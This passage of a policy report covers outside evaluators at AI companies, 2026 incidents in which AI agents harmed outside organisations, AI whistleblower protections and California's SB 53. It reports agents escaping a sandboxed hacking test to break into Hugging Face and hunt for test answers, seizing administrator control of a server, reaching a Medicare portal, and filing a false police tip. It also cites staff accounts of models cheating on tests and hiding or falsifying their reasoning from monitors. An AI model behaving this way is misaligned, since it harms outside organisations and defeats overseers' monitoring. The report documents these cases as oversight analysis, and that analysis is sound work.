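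OpenAI announced a similar scheme in mid-November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It made agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two organisations that study the inner workings and behaviour of AI models, Transluce and Goodfire.

| | METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | METR's embedded team at Anthropic | OpenAI's four assessors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public start | Work began on 12 August 2026 | Announced on 15 October 2026 | Announced in mid-November 2026 |
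| Access | Internal data, documents and interviews, but no use of unreleased models | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools | Whatever falls within each assessor's agreed scope |
| Who publishes | METR | METR | Each assessor, independently |
| What the company can remove | Any non-public information | Certain sensitive information | Confidential information |
| Other limits | Anthropic could decline requests | Anthropic cannot veto a report | OpenAI can request a delay |

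Anthropic's terms for the embedded team are better on paper than those for the acceleration study, which let Anthropic redact anything not already public. The improvement may be small in practice, because Anthropic counts information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and METR cannot explain how fast a company is progressing without discussing both.

OpenAI's scheme involves several organisations, so no single evaluator's judgement or relationship with the company decides what the public hears. But if each assessor examines a different subject, they cannot check one another's conclusions. OpenAI also has the right to request delays, and when models change every few months, a report that arrives two months late may describe a model that staff have already replaced. How serious this is depends on whether assessors can refuse such a request.

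Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. Those examiners work for a public authority, which can demand records by law, read them in confidence and order the bank to change its behaviour. METR, which does not work for a public authority, can publish its conclusions, but it needs Anthropic's permission to pass the redacted evidence to Byrne's committee and cannot order the company to do anything.

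EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, has argued that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. Nobody can repeat METR's study from the published version, but a second organisation could repeat it without making any secrets public if Anthropic gave it the same data. In October Anthropic was in early discussions with several more evaluators, including Hugging Face, but had given employee-like access only to METR.

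## Incidents inside AI companies that governments learned of late

Byrne's committee knew that METR's full report existed when it asked for it, but in several incidents in 2026, people outside the companies did not know there was anything to ask about. Models in training or testing got into other organisations' systems or sent them false information, and some of those organisations learned of it only months later.

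The dates of three of these cases are well documented. In June an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, got into a data portal run by Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. In July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a murder.

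A government can learn of an incident late because the company doesn't notice what its model has done, or because the company notices and doesn't tell anyone. The table separates the two delays as far as the published dates allow.

| Incident | Model | Happened | Company noticed | Affected organisation heard | Public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | A research model used inside OpenAI | 19 June | By 12 August, up to 54 days later | 10 September, at least 29 days later | About 24 September, 14 days later |
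| Hugging Face | Mainly an unreleased OpenAI model, with some involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol | 11–13 July | 19 July, 8 days after it began | 20 July, 1 day later | 16 July from Hugging Face, which did not know whose model it was; 21 July from OpenAI |
| False police tip | Claude Haiku 4.5, a released model, in an automated test | 18 July | Reportedly more than two months later | 7 October, 81 days after the tip | 9 October, 2 days later |

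The Medicare dates are in Australian time. In the United States it was still 18 June when the breach happened.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face intrusion

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking a test of hacking ability. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the test environment was supposed to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got online anyway and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test.

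Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (Axios, 2026) reports that Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous AI system was responsible, but not which model. The day after the announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but only as a worried customer asking whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, OpenAI began investigating after an alert about strange activity inside its own network. A day later, the two companies found that they were looking at the same stolen credentials.

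OpenAI reported quickly once it understood what had happened, but it had missed earlier chances to understand. In May, agents in training started leaving messages for one another on an internal server, and by 26 May some were using it to reach the internet. A team at OpenAI noticed some of this around that time. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents using the server in the same way, and the on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after the server crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. OpenAI fixed the flaws it knew about and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. By the next day, agents had reached the internet again.

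OpenAI explained in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders handling the July response had not known about the message board or understood why it mattered. At least two groups of staff had already seen it. This could have happened without anyone hiding anything, but it left the leaders about as uninformed as if someone had. OpenAI concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response. A legal duty to report incidents would probably not have helped in June, because the people responsible for filing the report did not know what they were dealing with.

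OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to analyse the incident independently. They produced 91 pages, but OpenAI had asked them to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period includes the break-in but not the warnings in May and June or the six days before OpenAI's alert. The public has to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn what its staff knew before the break-in and why nobody acted on it.

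### Four weeks in which OpenAI knew and Australia did not

The Medicare breach is the clearest case of slow reporting. In November the Australian government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranges into a timeline. Somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, it retrieved public and non-public files from the Medicare portal.

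OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of old records covering "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company emailed Services Australia on 10 September, saying it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient-level records, personal information or credentials, or kept access to the server.

The size of the review reasonably explains why OpenAI found the breach so late, though the late discovery also means that nothing had caught the agent at the time. It explains the following four weeks much less well. OpenAI may have needed time to confirm the breach or to deal with more urgent findings first. But in July it had taken only a day to warn the maker of its own server software about a flaw that its agents had exploited. In a public update on 28 July, OpenAI (2026) also promised to keep notifying the owners of services whose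 accounts its models had used without permission.

This delay mattered because the portal still had the flaw, which Services Australia could have fixed in August had it known. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, so OpenAI knew about it for at least 29 days before the government did.

The Australian government then added its own delay. OpenAI had emailed an address meant for security tips from the public, and nobody at the agency looked at the email for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A direct message to the institute might have avoided most of that delay. Government staff also worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready to.

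The public learned of the breach from the government. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's announcement on 24 September, 97 days after the breach. The information had been in a government inbox for the last 14 of those days, so OpenAI was not the only cause of the delay.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI. He described the breach in a speech at the United Nations, called it "unacceptable" and told OpenAI's Sam Altman that he was disappointed by the slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*). Hollingworth also reported that the incident might have affected three other government systems. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports his complaint about the delay, which the dates support.

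### A tip that the police already had

Anthropic had assigned Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model filled it in, writing that it might have seen someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts or enter personal data, among other things, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

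Anthropic's Claude AI submitted a false tip through a website, which marked it as spam and never forwarded it. The police had the tip in their records from the start but found it only after Anthropic told them about it on 7 October (Associated Press, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

Slow detection probably caused most of this delay. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover the tip. If so, Anthropic told the police within 19 days of discovering it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

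Anthropic wrote in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that this case and similar ones had "minimal real-world impact". It attributed most of them to persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. A gap in the instructions explains the police tip better, since no restriction stood in the model's way. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour, in effect admitting that the monitoring had not been good enough.

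Anthropic briefed the White House on the cases that involved American government agencies and notified each agency. It did not name the organisations in its public report, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. The public knows about Philadelphia because the police issued their own statement. Unless the other agencies do the same, people who use their websites may never learn that a model interfered with the sites.

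### Which incidents involved a hidden model

Only the Hugging Face intrusion clearly involved a hidden capability. The model mainly responsible was about the same size as GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Only a few staff used it, for internal research. On 21 July OpenAI called it a "pre-release model", which suggested that customers would eventually get it. A week later the company corrected this, saying it had never intended to release the model. Without the intrusion, outsiders might never have learned the model existed.

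Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a separate test that month in which another unreleased model, from the same family as OpenAI's later model Astra, gave itself administrator access to one of OpenAI's own systems. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that several of its models, including an unreleased research model, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

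The Medicare case is less clear, because the agent may have been more capable than any model on sale or only less restricted. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) calls it a research model, and Information Age reports that it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. Restrictions can matter a lot. The version of GPT-5.6 Sol that took part in the Hugging Face intrusion had fewer safeguards than the one customers could buy, and it repeated one of the unreleased model's attacks by itself.

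Haiku 4.5 was an ordinary product whose abilities anyone could test. The only thing outsiders did not know was that Anthropic was letting it act on randomly chosen websites. A rule that covered only unreleased models would therefore not have applied to the Philadelphia tip, and perhaps not to the Medicare breach either.

If Hugging Face had known about OpenAI's model in advance, it might have asked OpenAI to search its own records when the two companies spoke on 17 July, which could have saved two or three days. But Hugging Face might still not have suspected the model, since OpenAI knew all about it and did not suspect it.

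### What the law required

The most relevant duty is in Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires companies that provide the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. But the duty begins when a company puts a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out, and OpenAI never released the model mainly responsible for the intrusion commercially. GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product, so its smaller part in the intrusion might have triggered the duty. Haiku 4.5 was also on the market, but a tip that was marked as spam is unlikely to count as a serious incident.

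Even where such a duty applies, the company has to tell a regulator, which may not be the organisation that needs to know. California's deadlines for reporting critical safety incidents likewise require a report to the state. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, though its government plans to introduce one in 2027. Ordinary data-breach laws mostly put the duty to notify on whoever holds the data, but Services Australia had not noticed the breach and so could not report it, and no personal data seems to have leaked anyway. None of these rules clearly obliged OpenAI to warn Services Australia, or Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police.

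Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, wants the law to require companies to publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did. Such records would let outsiders check a company's account of an incident, including the parts its invited reviewers did not examine. Publishing them would not necessarily help companies discover incidents sooner, because OpenAI already had the records of the Medicare breach and still took up to 54 days to find the breach in them.

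A deadline for telling the affected organisation would be simpler. If OpenAI had been required to report the breach within three days of noticing it, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August at the latest. The deadline would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice, and a deadline alone could even lengthen such delays. OpenAI found the breach by searching old records, and a company that must report whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly, unless the law also requires it to monitor its models.

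## What a developer's own staff know and may say

Before the Hugging Face intrusion, some OpenAI staff had seen warning signs that never reached the leaders who later handled the intrusion. Employees are often the only people who could warn outsiders about an unreleased model. Whether they do depends on how much the company lets them know and what they risk by speaking.

### Restricted groups in practice

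The best-documented restricted group is the one OpenAI set up in 2024 around o1, a reasoning model code-named Strawberry. Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown* reports that only employees cleared for the project could discuss it in shared offices. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security* reports that OpenAI has since limited access to other projects in the same way, a practice known as "information tenting". These limits apply even to senior staff, and teams develop sensitive models on computers with no internet connection. City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* adds that the system has frustrated some teams and slowed their work together.

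Keeping a secret within a small group does make theft harder, because spies have fewer people to bribe and hackers have fewer accounts to take over. It also makes leaks easier to trace. American officials had warned AI companies about industrial espionage, especially from China. Press reports also connect OpenAI's measures with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI accuses of copying ChatGPT's performance cheaply. But tenting does little to prevent such copying, because a competitor can train its own model on a public chatbot's answers.

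To protect a model's weights and training method, a developer has to limit who can copy the files and who knows the method. That is no reason to hide from other employees that the model exists, how it did in safety tests or what it is being used for. OpenAI's tents seem to hide some of this too, since people outside them could not take part in conversations about o1.

Anthropic appears to share its models more widely, since most of its employees got Mythos Preview and Model 4. But it has not said how many people could use the model whose full internal deployment it delayed in the autumn, or who chose those people. OpenAI has disclosed only that few staff used the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion. Even less is public about restricted groups at Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

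Restricting knowledge to a small group leaves fewer people to notice misuse and makes it harder for those people to object. Suppose an executive asks an engineer in the group to switch off a model's activity logs. The engineer may wonder whether this is normal, but asking a colleague outside the group would break the rules. Anonymous complaints offer little anonymity when only ten people could have written them. If a legislature later investigates, most of the staff can truthfully testify that they knew nothing.

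### What employees told Axios

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some of the more than two dozen sources thought researchers could solve the problem. Others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

The sources said that the models had become difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. One cause was reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests. More capable models also get better at earning that reward by cheating. The most advanced models had hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety.

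An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might hold back "even when it costs us", and pointed out that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow for more security. As Mills quotes them, neither spokesperson denied that staff have these doubts or answered the complaint about executives.

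Mills does not say how many of the anonymous sources work at each company, or how many have used the models themselves. An OpenAI employee could know about a restricted model only from rumour. Worried employees are also more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so two dozen sources cannot show how common their view is among thousands of staff.

Public evidence supports some of what they said. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years, so the internal models are certainly powerful. Anthropic's alignment lead wrote publicly in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The article is good evidence that there is a serious dispute inside both companies, but it is poor evidence of how many people are on each side.

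### The disputes of 2024

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees had to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company, to keep equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the work on *AI 2027*, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI removed the policy after the press reported on the agreements. The Information reports that whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to investigate.

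In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried the signatories did not involve illegal acts. The letter also argued that AI companies have financial incentives to avoid effective oversight. A California Assembly analysis quoted that passage when legislators were considering an earlier AI safety bill. One of the letter's demands was that companies not punish staff who go public after other channels have failed.

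### What company policies now provide

OpenAI has met some of these demands. Its staff have had an "Integrity Line" for anonymous reports since April 2024, and the policy it published in January 2026 covers contractors and interns as well as employees. They may report any good-faith concern that a model could harm customers, other people or society. They may also go to outside authorities, including Congress and California's Attorney General, without telling the company first.

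The same policy lists leaks to the media as misconduct. In its announcement, OpenAI added that current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets unless the law protects the disclosure, and cited national security as a reason. The company therefore still rejects the letter's demand about going public, at least in the United States. In an appendix for the European Union, it acknowledges that the law there may protect public disclosure in a few situations, for example if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

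OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. Its compliance team checks whether the right decision-makers have enough information, and can take the matter to senior leaders or a committee of the board. The policy states that this is not a formal investigation. The process works much better for an engineer who fears that managers have overlooked a test result than for one who objects to a decision they made knowingly, because in the second case the team may conclude that the right people have already considered the matter.

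Anthropic published part of its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports people who report problems at AI companies, describes the published part in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). That part covers only suspected breaches of the company's own safety rules, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other kinds of misconduct under policies it had not published. Anonymous reports go to the executive responsible for the safety rules, at the time Jared Kaplan, and reports about that executive go to the company's president. Anthropic also promised internal and external reviews of how well the policy works.

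In early 2026 AIWI still listed Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI as having published no such policy. The Information reported that one company, which it did not name, had responded to AIWI's campaign to get the policies published with a cease-and-desist letter.

Publishing the rules lets employees check them before they need them, but it does not show whether a company follows them. AIWI cites SEC figures showing that 95% of people in the agency's documented retaliation cases had first reported internally, so many employers punished people who had used the approved channel. This does not prove that internal reporting is more dangerous, because most whistleblowers start there anyway, including 75% of those in successful SEC cases in 2021.

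### California's protection

In 2025 the California Legislature passed SB 53, which prohibits developers of advanced AI from punishing certain employees for reporting dangers and from using contracts to silence them. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. In January 2026, the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* identified only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known to meet this condition.

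The strongest protection is for "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. They need only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. They can report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority, their superiors or another covered employee with the authority to investigate.

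A catastrophic risk must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape its developer's or user's control. The definition covers internal use, but the Institute for Law & AI points out that a cyberattack or theft by a model does not count if a person directed it. The definition would therefore mostly exclude an executive's secret use of an obedient model to gain power, as in the scenarios from Forethought and the AI Futures Project.

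SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting dangers. The employee who makes a report receives monthly updates, and the company's officers and directors see the reports at least once a quarter, except for anyone accused in a report. A board can therefore hear about a problem that the chief executive would prefer to hide. But the law does not explicitly forbid the company from trying to identify who made a report.

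Under SB 53, if an employee sues and shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This helps employees because motives are hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination, which she denies. Concerns like hers might fall below SB 53's threshold for catastrophe. The fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, though an employee who wins in court can also receive damages.

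### An engineer outside the safety team

Suppose an engineer maintains the computers at the company that developed Heron, the invented model introduced at the beginning. The engineer finds that a large share of the chips is running a model nobody has mentioned. The company is large, and SB 53 applies to it. The law's protection depends on what else the engineer learns.

| What the engineer learns | Does California law protect a report to the authorities? |
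|---|---|
| The company is using an undisclosed model | Not unless the engineer reasonably believes that this breaks a law |
| The company has made a materially false public statement about the model's catastrophic risks | Yes, for any employee |
| The model could help someone make a biological weapon, but the company has broken no law | Only if the engineer is a covered employee and the danger is large enough |
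| An executive is using the model, without monitoring, to gain political influence | Probably not, unless this breaks another law or the company's published safety framework |

Keeping an internal model secret does not in itself violate SB 53. The company may have failed to mention the model's risks in the summaries it must send the state, but the summaries are confidential, so an engineer has no easy way to check. Without evidence of a violation, the engineer may not have the reasonable cause the law requires.

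It is also unclear whether the engineer is a covered employee. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a broad reading could include anyone who works on information security, because the theft of a model's weights can be a critical safety incident. A narrow reading would include only specialists in catastrophic risk. Until a court decides, an engineer who reports a danger cannot be sure of being covered. A contractor doing the same work would probably have no protection under SB 53.

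The engineer might do better to tell someone on the safety team, who is more clearly covered and could report the danger to the Attorney General. But that colleague may not have access to the model either, and would have to rely on the engineer's account. At OpenAI, the engineer could use the company's policy, which lets all staff report potentially catastrophic safety issues to the Attorney General. Going to a newspaper would be riskier, because SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when the danger is imminent.

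A report might also achieve little. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* notes that the Attorney General's office, which has announced plans to hire an AI expert, will need to understand and test claims such as a model escaping control. The Attorney General can pass reports to the Legislature, the Governor or the federal government, but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's contract with the federal government. Secrecy clauses in a defence contract, like the one OpenBrain has in *AI 2027*, could therefore weaken the protection when the government wants secrecy.

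### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups urged the Senate's health, education, labor and pensions committee to back the bill. The health committee had taken no recorded action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*.

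Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons then proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. That bill was still unfinished on 6 October, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to the committees in charge of it (*Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). The amendment would have a much better chance of becoming law as part of the defence bill than Grassley's original bill has had, but negotiators can still remove it.

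The federal proposal would help the engineer more than California's law does. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, it would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whatever their job and with no 50-casualty threshold. The version in the defence bill would also cover contractors. Under this standard, an employee who had foreseen the Hugging Face intrusion could have warned the government, but it is unclear whether current law would have protected the warning. The engineer would still need evidence of a danger beyond the existence of a secret model.

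The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, a federal law, protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. It may help staff at Anthropic, which has gone public. If Anthropic hid a model's dangers from investors in a way that broke securities law, its staff could report that whether or not they worked on a safety team.

### When fewer people need to know

Better legal protection makes each employee more willing to speak, but automation may reduce the number who have anything to report. Suppose each person who knows about some misuse independently has a 2% chance of reporting it within a year. If 200 people know, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^200, or about 98%. If ten people know, it is only 18%. A law that doubled each person's chance of reporting to 4% would raise the figure for the group of ten to 34%, still far below the figure for 200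 people without the law.

Real employees do not decide independently. An executive who plans to misuse a model will choose loyal people, which makes a report less likely than calculated. But a few safety researchers with full access may understand a danger that 200 programmers would miss. The leak in *AI 2027* was possible only because human researchers were still examining Agent-4.

Staff could still act as a check in 2026. Google needed people to help with most of its code changes, and more than two dozen sources who knew about the unreleased models talked to Axios. If AI takes over more of the research, a company will be able to leave most of its staff out of a project without slowing it down.

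Companies could protect their weights and training methods and still tell the whole safety team which models are in use, who can use them and for what. Safety staff, who have the strongest legal protection, would then know enough to report problems. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish yearly figures on reports from covered employees. A low number will be hard to interpret, because employees who know nothing about a model cannot report problems with it.

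## California's law on reporting risks from internal use

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires the largest developers to tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. It also protects employees who report dangers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. In its analysis of the bill, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection calls the approach "very light-touch". Companies must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, but the law sets no standard for how well they must do it.

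### Whom the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and a frontier developer as a company that trains one. Only large frontier developers, those whose combined revenue with affiliates exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, have to publish a safety framework and report to the state on internal use.

The revenue condition exempts some of the companies most relevant to secret internal use, because a developer that keeps its models to itself earns nothing from selling them. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, could train a model far above the compute threshold and still not have to report on how it uses the model. It would only have to report serious incidents, as frontier developers of any size must.

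California's law defines "deploy" as letting a third party use, modify or copy a model, or combine it with other software. This excludes use by a company's own staff. The law also excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so they can help develop or evaluate it. METR or a government laboratory could therefore test a model for months without triggering any duty to publish. Releasing a model to a few chosen customers does count as deployment. Anthropic deployed Mythos Preview when it gave the model to selected organisations in April 2026, although the law's duties applied only if the model was above the compute threshold.

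A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new frontier model. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The law doesn't require a transparency report for a model that the developer never deploys.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and it covers risks from developing and storing a model as well as using it. But it excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government, so a company would apparently not have to report the dangers of a secret model that it runs for the armed forces.

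### What the published framework must say

A large developer must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk, and then follow it. Several required topics concern unreleased models. The company must explain how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards before it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". It must describe how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft, including by insiders. It must also describe how it manages the risks of internal use, such as a model getting around the people and systems that oversee it.

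The review before extensive internal use resembles what METR asked for in January 2025. But the law does not define "extensively", and a company could argue that use by 20 people is not extensive, even if those 20 have most of its computing power. The framework also describes procedures rather than particular models, so the public could read how a company would decide whether to use Heron, the invented model introduced earlier, without learning that Heron exists.

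A company that breaks its own framework violates the law, which makes its promises enforceable but also gives it a reason to promise little. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and explain the change within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and security details from the published text as long as it describes what kind of information it removed and why, and keeps the unredacted text for five years.

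### The summaries sent to the state

A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" every three months. The developer may instead choose "another reasonable schedule" and inform the office in writing. It does not need the office's approval, though the Attorney General could presumably argue in court that the schedule was unreasonable.

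This provision does not itself require an assessment. Whether and when a company must assess a model depends mostly on its own framework, and until it has assessed one, it has nothing to summarise. SB 53 lists what a transparency report must contain, but not what the summaries must contain. A company could apparently write that internal use poses little catastrophic risk without naming a model, giving a test score or explaining what its staff use the model for. It also need not report how much of its computing power goes to internal research.

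The summaries are exempt from the state's public records law, and Cal OES must restrict them to personnel with "a specific need to know". The office and the Attorney General may share incident reports and whistleblowers' reports with the Legislature, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The law also requires the office to review incident reports, but does not require it to review the summaries. A worrying summary could therefore go unread, and legislators might never find out about it.

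According to the committee's analysis, an earlier, stronger version of the bill would have made companies publicly disclose their risk assessments for internal models. Amendments meant to satisfy the bill's opponents replaced public disclosure with confidential summaries. They also removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, which could have shown whether a company's summaries matched its assessments.

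The Legislature justified confidentiality by arguing that publication could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold details, since a thief might learn from a summary which model to steal or which safeguard is weakest, but it does not explain why the public cannot learn which companies have sent a summary.

A company that fails to send a summary faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies to failing to follow its framework, failing to report an incident, and making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. An earlier version of the bill set the maximum at $10 million. Even for the smallest company that counts as large, $1 million is about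 0.2% of annual revenue.

### A model that arrives the day after a summary

Suppose Heron's developer is a large frontier developer, and Heron is above the compute threshold. The company sends a summary on 31 March, and its staff start using Heron on 1 April. The table shows the latest dates on which the state and the public would first hear of Heron, if the company assesses it in time for the next summary and names it there.

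| Release lag | State hears, with summaries every three months | State hears, with summaries every six months | Public hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 1 June, from the published report | 1 June, from the published report | 1 June |
| Six months | 30 June, from the summary | 30 September, from the summary | 1 October |
| Never released | 30 June, from the summary | 30 September, from the summary | Never |

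With a two-month lag, officials learn of Heron from the company's website on the same day as everyone else, after 61 days of internal use, and the summary arrives too late to tell them anything new. With a six-month lag, officials learn of Heron from the summary after 90 days, three months before the public. If the company has chosen to send summaries every six months, they learn of it only one day before the public.

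A start date just after a summary is the worst case. If Heron were equally likely to enter use on any day of the quarter, a two-month lag would give the state some advance notice two times out of three. The notice would average about 20 days, counting the times when there is none as zero. Two months is also roughly the lag estimated for Anthropic in 2026, so the summaries would help most with companies that hold their models back longer.

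A company could add to the delay by finishing its assessment just after a summary is due. However, SB 53 mentions "written updates, as appropriate". A demanding regulator might read this as requiring an update when a much more capable model enters use, but the words could equally refer to changes in the schedule.

### Deadlines for incidents

A developer must report a critical safety incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use. Members of the public can also file reports, but they will rarely know about an incident inside a company.

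Most incidents described earlier would probably not qualify. The theft of a model's weights, or loss of control over a model, counts only if someone dies or is injured. Harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it meets the same threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. An incident that causes no harm counts only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it.

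In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the OpenAI hack, and that the law's sponsor, State Senator Scott Wiener, calls this a mistake. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (IT之家, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has blamed the compute threshold for the law's failure to cover the Hugging Face incident. The threshold can be only part of the explanation. Nobody is known to have died or been injured in the intrusion, so a lower threshold would probably not have made it reportable unless the Legislature also changed the definition of an incident.

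### The compute threshold

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models had advanced the frontier. The disclosure accompanied Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an essay on how companies could measure progress in order to limit it.

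SB 53's threshold counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, so a figure for pretraining alone would not show that a model falls below it. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, McCandlish clarified that Anthropic's figure includes the later stages. By that count, most of the Claude models released in 2026 were not frontier models under California law.

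When a company builds a model by continuing to train an older one, the law adds the older model's training to the total, but it is not clear that Anthropic's figure includes it. The law does not mention the computation spent on a larger model whose answers a company uses to train a smaller one, so a developer could train one very large model for internal use and use its answers to train capable models that stay below the threshold.

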